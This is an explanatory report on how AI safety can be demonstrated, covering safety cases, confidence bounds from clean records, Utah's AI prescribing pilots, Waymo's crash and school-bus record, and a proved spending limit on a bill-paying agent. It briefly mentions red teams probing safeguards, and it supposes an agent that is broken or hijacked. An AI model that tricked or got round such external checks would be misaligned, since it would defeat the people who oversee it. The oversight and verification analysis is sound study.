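# Showing that an AI system is not harmful: evidence, user control and outside protection

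## What it means to show that an AI system does no harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, screen job applicants, chat with teenagers and, in the US state of Utah, prescribe medicine. Their makers usually call them safe. Whether anyone else has good reason to believe this is a separate question, which regulators put to the builders of reactors, aircraft and drugs long before they put it to software companies. A good answer requires that somebody outside the company can check the evidence, and that the people exposed to the system, or an organisation acting for them, can stop it if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

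### Harm, risk and safety

In safety engineering, harm has traditionally meant physical damage, mainly to people's health but also to property. Engineers later added psychological injury and damage to the environment. Discussions of AI often extend the term to discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) is not much concerned with whether these wider harms are classed as safety or ethics issues, as long as the people who assess a system take them into account. This seems right, since a biased hiring filter can cost someone a year's income without causing any physical injury.

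Harm alone cannot be the test, though, since surgeons cut people on purpose. Habli therefore defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, so a fair chance of dry skin may be a smaller risk than a tiny chance of death. Measurement cannot settle whether a risk is unacceptable, because that depends on who bears it and what the alternatives are. A patient two hours from the nearest clinic may sensibly accept an error rate that a patient next door to one would refuse. Habli concludes that the people affected, or representatives they trust, have to take part in the decision.

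Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after all the safeguards are in place, and for a useful system it is never zero. A cream strong enough to clear acne can also irritate skin, and a program that turned every patient away would prevent the irritation but leave the acne untreated. Testing can't show that the risk is zero either, because nobody can try a system in every situation it will meet, and a finite run of good results can only put an upper limit on the failure rate that is above zero. Mathematical proof doesn't have this limit, but it covers only properties that somebody can state exactly, and it depends on assumptions about everything else.

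Habli highlights two difficulties that AI adds. The first is under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a system and the concrete requirements its developers built it to meet. For example, nobody can test whether a medical chatbot does things it must never do until those things have been written down. The second is opacity. Developers often cannot trace how a model arrived at an output, so they struggle to predict bad ones. Safety also depends on the people and setting around a model. The same software may be safe when an attentive doctor oversees it but dangerous in a clinic that bought it because it had too few doctors.

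A developer cannot show that an AI system is harmless, and can hope to show only that the residual risk of one use in one setting is below a level that the right people have accepted.

### From assertion to demonstration

To demonstrate that an AI system is safe is to state a safety claim and support it with evidence and an argument that someone other than the maker can check and could reject. Without that support, "our system is safe" is only an assertion. A demonstration has four parts, and it fails if any is missing.

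The claim has to name a use and a setting, and preferably a number. "The system prescribes acne creams to adults in Utah, and fewer than one prescription in a hundred is a mistake" is a useful claim because it could turn out to be false. The evidence can include test results, records from real use, proofs, and reports from people who tried to break the system. The argument explains why that evidence is relevant to the claim, and it often gets too little attention. A doctor can't conclude much about pregnant patients from good results with healthy thirty-year-olds unless somebody gives a reason why the results should carry over.

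The last part is a judge who can refuse to approve the system. A company that assesses its own system may do so fairly, but outsiders can't tell whether it has. Hiring an outside examiner helps only to the extent that the examiner can see the relevant evidence, and auditors of AI companies differ widely in how much they get to see. A refusal also needs consequences, because a judge is closer to a reviewer if the company can launch the system anyway.

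### The safety case

In industries where one failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power and aviation, operators were writing safety cases well before AI developers took an interest. In a safety case, the operator explains why a plant or aircraft is safe, and a regulator decides whether to accept the reasoning. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard: a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

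The structure is a tree. The main claim stands at the top, sub-claims that together would establish it hang below, and each branch ends in evidence. Engineers have standard notations for drawing such trees, including Goal Structuring Notation and Claims Arguments Evidence. An invented and much shortened example, for an AI that prescribes acne creams, might run like this:

- Claim: the system prescribes acne creams to Utah adults with mild or moderate acne, and harmful errors are rarer than a rate the state has accepted.
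  - Sub-claim: it turns away patients it should not treat. Evidence: test cases with minors, pregnant patients and severe acne, plus logs of every refusal.
  - Sub-claim: it picks a suitable cream for the rest. Evidence: physicians' reviews of its prescriptions.
  - Sub-claim: when a prescription goes wrong, somebody notices and the harm stays small. Evidence: complaint records, drills in shutting the system down, and what pharmacologists know about the permitted creams.

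Unlike a general statement about taking safety seriously, this structure lets critics challenge specific parts of the argument. Someone who doubts the physicians' reviews can dispute the second branch and ask how much of the main claim still holds without it.

A weakness of safety cases is that the party seeking approval usually writes them. The Institute therefore also asks for negative evidence, gathered by having a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) try to defeat the safeguards and report what happens. A red team's failure is reassuring only if the team was capable and had good reason to try hard, so the safety case must also show that both were true. In 2024 the Institute judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then, because too many of the methods depended on open research questions. Developers including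 Anthropic have since begun to publish safety arguments for their own models, and an outside review found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

### Control, and who holds it

Any demonstration that a system does no harm can be wrong. The testers may have missed a kind of patient, or the company may have changed the software afterwards. Suppose a company shows that its system makes at most 6 errors per 1,000 cases, but the true rate later rises to 30. If the system handles 1,000 cases a month and someone can stop it after one month, it makes 30 errors. If nobody can stop it for a year, it makes 360. The safety argument should include the power to stop the system because that power limits the harm when the other evidence proves wrong.

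Different parties can hold that power. User control is the user's power to set limits on a system, refuse its actions, stop it and reverse what it did. A user can easily have some of these abilities without the others. A patient, for instance, can stop using a cream but cannot undo an allergic reaction. User control also depends on noticing that something is wrong, which a patient with no medical training may be unable to do.

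Where users cannot protect themselves, somebody else has to. This report uses "protection body" as a working label for an organisation, independent of the maker, that acts for people exposed to a system. Several kinds of institution fit. A regulator may be able to withdraw permission, an attorney general can sue, a consumer group can test products and publish the results, and a school district can refuse to buy. A council of affected people may only be able to advise. Grouping them is useful because we can ask what each one can see and whether it can stop the system, even though the answers differ a great deal.

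Control needs evidence of its own. A stop button that nobody has pressed is a claim like any other.

### How much a run of clean cases proves

One small example is a pilot that Utah approved in October 2026, in which AI from a company called Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

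The pilot runs under a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state temporarily sets a rule aside for one company to see what happens. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a twelve-month "demonstration period". The state does not endorse anything by signing, and the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may choose only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

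What would the state learn if the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors? Let p be the true error rate. The chance that a single case goes well is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance that n of them in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. A high error rate makes a long clean run unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate under which the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the highest rate still standing is the one that solves

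(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The ceiling is about 3% for 100 clean cases and about 0.6% for 500. Solving the equation exactly gives 2.95% and 0.597%.

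The 3% figure is only an upper limit on the error rate. A system that made a mistake with one patient in every hundred would still get through its first 100 patients without an error about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is roughly 0.37. An error-free first stage therefore does little to distinguish a good system from a middling one. Whether 3% is low enough depends on how much harm an error does. It may well be for acne creams. For a drug where a mistake can kill, the state might want a limit of one in 10,000, and showing that would take 30,000 consecutive cases without an error.

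The arithmetic also leans on three assumptions, and each can fail in an ordinary way.

Judging a system's safety from past cases assumes that those cases are independent draws from the same pool of patients the system will meet later. Early users of an online acne service may be younger or healthier than later ones. Software also tends to repeat its errors. If the system mishandles one unusual combination of skin condition and medicine, it will probably do so every time, and 100 patients without that combination won't reveal the fault.

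It assumes the system does not change. If the company replaces the underlying model after the 300th patient, the first 300 results come from a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again at zero.

It also assumes that reviewers notice errors, which may be the weakest of the three assumptions. If they catch only a fraction s of the errors, the chance of a clean-looking record is (1 − sp)^n, and the ceiling rises to about 3/(sn). With reviewers who catch half the errors, 100 clean reviews put the ceiling at about 6%. If a second reviewer also catches half, independently of the first, together they catch three quarters and the ceiling falls to about 4%. But if both overlook the same errors, because both see only what the patient typed into a form, the second reviewer adds little.

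The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter first stage than the press report does, with two independent Utah physicians approving each prescription. Review is looser in the last stage, which requires monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions. In a month with 1,000 prescriptions, a 10% sample would have a one-in-ten chance of including an error that affects one prescription in 1,000.

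The state also allows some disagreement between the AI and the company's physicians. To leave the first stage, a company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the built-in rules that force the system to hand a case over. If the AI and physicians disagree in five of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. With the same observed rate over several hundred cases, the upper limit falls to 7 or 8%. The disagreement rate doesn't directly measure the AI's errors, because the physician may be wrong when they disagree and both may be wrong when they agree.

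### The earlier pilot: renewing prescriptions

Utah had already tried this on a larger scale. Since January 2026, the AI service Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions there for $4 each, from a list of about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a staged review in which the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician when its own rules require it, though state officials say physicians will keep sampling its output. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, counted the staged review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot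 Program*.

By the rule of three, 250 cases without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.2%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, which averages little more than one for each of the 190 medicines covered. A clean record on blood-pressure tablets doesn't show that the system is reliable for asthma inhalers. The state has since changed the terms to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat.

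The results so far come mostly from the company. Nolan (2026) reported that at launch Doctronic claimed its AI agreed with physicians 99.2% of the time. Figures for the first five months followed in May. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, and the reviewing clinicians mostly agreed with its recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* pointed out that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians; the state has started an independent review. In October the Utah radio station KUER published data that journalists had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, the data showed 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If each completed request counts as one filled prescription,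 at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250.

Doctronic now reports 97% agreement and no adverse events. The rule of three no longer applies, because three in every hundred cases were disagreements, and it matters what those disagreements were about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* partly addresses this, about three months into the pilot. Officials wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the company's analyses rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team had found possible weaknesses that users could exploit if they set out to trick the system. Officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

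Doctors objected to the reasoning more than to the numbers. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently across real patient populations. In the terms above, the evidence may be sound but the argument from it to the claim too weak. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who renew without it may stay on a poor treatment for years. If that is right, a reviewer who sees only the AI's questionnaire could approve a renewal that a doctor with the full record would have stopped, and the reviewer and the AI would still count as agreeing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses part of this problem by discussing whether the pilot should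 depend on access to patients' existing health records.

Human doctors also disagree with each other, which is a fair reply to some of this. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state expects companies to publish the rate of disagreement between AI and physicians alongside the measured rate among physicians. This comparison is much more useful than the 97% figure alone. But Habli warns that clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, can be the wrong standard for new situations.

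The dispute also showed who could stop the system. On 20 April 2026, eleven of the licensing board's fourteen members asked the state by letter to suspend the pilot at once. The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the board's role was advisory, and that the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". They added that the board could issue such letters only through public meetings. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the board's chair had learned of the programme from the news and that none of the five AI specialists then overseeing it was a doctor. State officials say that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, and the board now has a working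 group that meets regularly with the AI office.

The body with the medical knowledge had no power to stop the pilot. That power belonged to a body whose three official aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. The state still had a reasonable case for refusing to stop the pilot while a physician approved every renewal, but that case will get harder to make as physicians review fewer of them.

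Patients can ask for a human clinician at any point without giving a reason, and pharmacists can send a doubtful renewal to a physician. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and puts every prescription back under physician review. These measures protect against harms that somebody notices, but a patient whose medicine has stopped working without obvious signs may never have reason to use them.

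On 24 November 2026 the AI office published draft legislation that bears on the staged design, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). "Meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with authority to change or reject it. A review would not count if the clinician checked only a sample, checked afterwards, or had too many cases or too little time to judge the one at hand. Only the first stage of either pilot meets that standard. The draft would still allow the later stages, but only inside the sandbox, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable it would be liable for its mistakes as a health care provider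 is, and an injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

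## Driverless taxis: comparing crashes with human drivers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far more data than the Utah pilots, which had hundreds or thousands of cases to learn from. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo claims on its safety page that over this distance its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same places.

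The claim is specific enough to test. It relies on a human benchmark, which is the rate at which people cause the same harm when doing the same task under the same conditions. Most of the difficulty is in matching the conditions.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

In principle, the comparison requires four numbers: the number of crashes and the miles driven, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo supplies its own mileage. Its crash count comes from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

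Those reports include scrapes that a human driver might never report. NHTSA estimates that 60% of human drivers' crashes that only damage property, and 32% of those that injure someone, are not reported to police. Small counts also vary widely with the definition used. For 2024, the city of Austin recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car, while The Texas Tribune (2026) counted just under two dozen in federal data.

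Waymo's headline figures compare its cars with human drivers on three kinds of crash: those that injured anyone, those that set off an airbag, and those that seriously injured or killed someone. They leave out minor scrapes. For serious crashes, Waymo's staff request the police report and count the crash if the officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

The human crash rate comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. It then adjusts the human rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive. Suppose people crash twice per million miles downtown and once per million elsewhere, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.1 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 40% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is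 1.4, because people driving Waymo's routes would crash more often. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that police miss. It doesn't make this correction for crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury.

A less obvious step is to count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has done as badly as a Waymo that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles. But dividing crashes by miles gives the people one crash per 200 miles and the Waymo one per 100, which makes the Waymo look twice as bad.

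Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. If another driver hits a Waymo taxi stopped at a red light, the crash counts in Waymo's rate, just as it would count in the human rate if a person had been driving the taxi. This way the company doesn't have to judge its own blame, but the figures don't measure how often its taxis cause crashes.

### What the figures show

The largest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees. It covers 56.7 million miles. The biggest reduction was in crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer that caused injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out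 of Arguments* reports 85% fewer serious injury crashes.

The 85% reduction in serious crashes is based on only about two crashes. At a rate of about 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had around 12 over that distance, and 85% fewer is about two. By the method worked through below, two crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

According to Waymo, the estimate has since risen to 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. Each total includes all the earlier miles, so the newer figures mainly make the estimate more precise rather than confirming it independently.

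Anyone can recover the latest counts from the published percentages. Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, and this was 94.8% fewer, so people would have had 55/0.948, or about 58. Waymo had 3. The same arithmetic works for each area, using its miles and its human rate:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Serious crashes observed |
|---|---|---|---|
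| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | about 33 | 2 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | about 9 | 1 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | about 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | about 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | about 2 | 0 |

With slightly different luck, the 3 could have been a 1 or a 7. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the long-run average for this many miles is m, the chance of exactly k crashes is

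e^(−m) × m^k / k!

A 95% interval keeps every value of m under which the actual count would not be too surprising. At the upper end, the chance of seeing 3 crashes or fewer is 2.5%:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

The solution is m ≈ 8.77. At the lower end, the chance of seeing 3 or more crashes is 2.5%, which gives m ≈ 0.62. Dividing both by the 58 expected crashes gives ratios of 0.151 and 0.011, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%.

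Crashes with any injury are much more numerous, with about 183 against 1,024 expected, so the interval is narrower, at roughly 79% to 85% fewer. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, which were 48% below the expected number (88 against 169) and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The figures for individual cities need more caution. Waymo reports "100% fewer" serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and would have none about one time in seven. Having no serious crashes over so few miles does not rule out a rate somewhat worse than the human one.

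These intervals allow for chance but not for a wrong benchmark. Even so, the data would need a very large error for Waymo's cars to be as dangerous as the average driver on these streets. San Francisco's human rate for serious crashes is almost four times that of Phoenix, and a sceptic might suspect that the adjustment inflated it. If Phoenix's rate applied everywhere, human drivers would have had about 27 serious crashes, and Waymo's 3 would still be 89% fewer. Waymo could also have missed some crashes, since it marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report. Three missed crashes would double its count, but the reduction against the original benchmark would still be about 90%.

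### Deaths

Deaths are rarer, so the same mileage says much less about them. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how much less in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three, with miles in place of prescriptions, then gives the distance n:

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

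A fleet would need to drive that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's total is now just under 275 million miles, but it does not meet RAND's condition of no deaths, because people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another vehicle. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Neither death appears to have been the software's fault. But Waymo's comparison includes other crashes regardless of fault, so considering fault only for deaths would bias the result.

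With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3 and the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo recently added around 50 million miles in a quarter, so it would need about another year and a half without a further death. Even then, a fair test would need a death rate for the streets where Waymo drives, because RAND's national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has published such benchmarks but has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and for now it includes deaths in its serious-injury category.

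Waymo has indirect evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. They have no driver who could be drunk or texting, and the software is designed to keep to the speed limit. When Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in them, the car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. I expect some of that advantage to carry over to real roads, but the results depend on how Waymo models the behaviour of other road users.

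### Who has checked it

Waymo's employees wrote most of this research, which is a reason for suspicion, but outsiders can redo much of it. Waymo publishes the identification number of each crash report, so anyone can match its list against the federal records, and the data behind the neighbourhood adjustment. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from the company. But even if Waymo had driven only half the miles it reports, human drivers would have had about 29 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo's 3 would still be about 90% fewer.

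Journal reviewers examined the method, and the reinsurance company Swiss Re contributed data on insurance claims, which, unlike crash counts, depend partly on who was liable. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. These results agree with the crash data. However, three of the six people who wrote the first Swiss Re paper also worked on Waymo's crash studies, so the claims are better described as a second source of evidence than as an independent team's work.

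Two outside reviews of Waymo covered its procedures, not how often its cars crash. One audit found that its remote assistance, in which staff give guidance to cars in confusing situations, follows industry best practice. In the other, the testing company TÜV SÜD verified Waymo's programme for emergency crews. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, has praised Waymo for publishing its data, but that is not an endorsement of the results.

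### Which drivers, roads and software

The average human driver is a fairly low standard for comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its car in simulation with a sober driver who always watches the road. It cannot make the same comparison with real crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Public data on professional taxi drivers also lack mileage. The later Swiss Re study compared Waymo's cars with people driving recent car models, a harder standard than the average driver, and still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

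The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether Waymo's cars would reduce injuries in its current traffic should compare them with the average driver. That comparison is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful professional driver.

The injury comparison may also favor driverless taxis because they have no driver to injure and sometimes carry nobody. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Its taxis had 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

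Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Comparing them with human drivers in the same areas is fair, but the result may not apply elsewhere. None of these areas gets much snow, for instance. Two recalls in 2026 show that new conditions can expose new faults. NHTSA described one fault that could make cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and another that could take them into closed construction zones on freeways.

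Waymo's software also changes while the crashes are being counted. Waymo pools the data from every release because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It says it assesses each release against a safety case before launch. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect. But a fault that arrives with one release and lasts two months, like one Waymo had in the autumn of 2025, will hardly change an average built up over years, especially if it has not yet caused a crash.

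### The school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 17 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on past the stop arm.

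Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The Austin Independent School District had counted more. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the fix when those five happened, so they do not show that the fix failed.

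Later incidents are harder to explain away. On 1 December, according to the district's police chief, a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes another case, on 12 January 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It found that the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

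Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, which supports Waymo's point that people are a poor standard around school buses. But the incident also shows why correcting one software fault may not be enough. The recall report attributes the problem to the software's own reasoning about blocked traffic, while in this case the car had acted correctly until a person gave it wrong information.

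On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and the query could end without a new recall.

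"Most" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty release was on the road for about two months and the period after the fix is much longer. It would be more useful to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the fix. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, but it treats the incident totals as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

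*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) includes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. If true, this is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and violations are cited only when a camera or an officer catches them.

None of the incidents under review is known to have injured a child, and an illegal pass without a collision does not count as a crash. This limits what the 95% figure can prove. When an Austin television station asked about the buses, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than the human benchmark (Koopman reproduces the statement in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*). That is good evidence about pedestrians in general, but it does not show that the cars stop for school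 buses. The district could check that much faster from its own cameras. Since there had been 1.5 violations a week, two ordinary school weeks without one would have been reasonable evidence that the rate had fallen.

### What the district could do

In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had made more thorough updates and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating", the district's police chief told WSMV (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). When Waymo announced the recall in December, it again said it would not suspend service.

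Neither the city nor the school district could restrict Waymo's hours, because Texas law has left the regulation of self-driving vehicles to the state since 2017, as the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The district could mail the company a $300 ticket for each violation, or $5,700 for nineteen. It could also publish the videos and threaten to sue.

The videos probably mattered more than the fines, because the district had little authority and got results mainly by passing its evidence to NHTSA, which had more. Four days after the district's letter, NHTSA's head of defect investigations wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped during the hours in question, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. NHTSA can compel answers, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day and a maximum of about $139 million.

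Waymo could have agreed to a pause at school times without shutting down its business. During the 2026 recalls, it restricted freeway driving and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while engineers worked on permanent remedies. A pause at school times would have taken its cars off the road during some of its busiest hours, and it might have put some passengers into human-driven cars with a higher crash rate. Waymo's argument against the pause is serious, but the company also had a financial interest in avoiding one because it would have lost fares.

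Texas has since gained more power over the companies. A 2025 law has required them to hold a state permit since 28 May 2026, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026). This power still belongs to the state, not to the schools.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging, while Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024. A regulator that relies on a company's own accident reports has good reason to treat an incomplete report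 as a safety problem in itself.

### Passengers and emergency crews

A Waymo passenger can ask the car to pull over or call the company's support staff, but cannot take over the driving. This limited user control does not help people who never agreed to the ride, such as a child crossing in front of a bus.

Emergency crews sometimes need to move a driverless car immediately. The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026 that a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin, and that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it. Waymo says it has trained nearly 1,000 emergency workers. But Austin fire captain Matt McElearney told Axios Austin that crews had repeatedly reported cars missing hand signals and school bus stop arms. He wants rules that give emergency workers more authority to take control of the vehicles.

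## Machine-checked proofs: what they guarantee and what they assume

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys an exact rule for every input it could receive. The proof covers inputs that nobody has ever tried, whereas a crash record like Waymo's covers only what has already happened.

A machine-checked proof needs a specification, which states exactly what a program must or must not do, and a model of the program, which describes mathematically what each instruction does. The proof derives the specification from the model in steps small enough for another program, the proof checker, to confirm each one.

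It doesn't matter much who writes the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models, even though they sometimes produce confident nonsense. If a proof fails, the model has to try again. Checkers are small enough for experts to examine closely, and an outsider who distrusts the company can run one independently.

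### A spending limit, proved

Suppose an AI agent pays a household's bills and may spend at most $100 a week. A small program, the gate, stands between the agent and the bank account and keeps a tally of the money it has sent. When the agent asks to pay an amount a, the gate follows two rules:

- If a is more than zero, and the tally plus a is at most 100, add a to the tally and send the money.
- Otherwise, refuse.

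The specification is that the gate never sends more than $100 in a week. Let T be the gate's tally. At the start of the week, T is 0 and the gate has sent nothing, so the limit holds. Now suppose that before some request, T equals the money sent so far and is at most 100. If the gate refuses the request, nothing changes. If it pays an amount a, it has first checked that T + a ≤ 100, so the new tally still equals the money sent and is still within the limit. Since both properties hold at the start and every request preserves them, they hold after any number of requests.

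This argument does not depend on the agent, so the household would lose at most $100 a week whether the agent was a well-behaved language model, a broken one, or one that a thief had taken over. Observing the agent for any number of weeks without a problem could not establish this limit.

Trying to write the proof can also expose mistakes. If the programmer forgot to require a to be more than zero, a request to pay −$500 at the start of the week would pass the check and lower the tally to −500, but the bank would ignore the negative payment. The agent could then send $600. Testing a thousand ordinary bills would not reveal the mistake, but the proof would fail at this point because the tally would no longer equal the money sent.

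The model can be wrong even when the proof is right. This model assumes that the gate handles one request at a time. If the bank runs two copies of the gate to save time, both might read a tally of $80 and each approve a $15 payment, bringing the total paid out to $110. The checker would still accept the proof because this cannot happen in the model.

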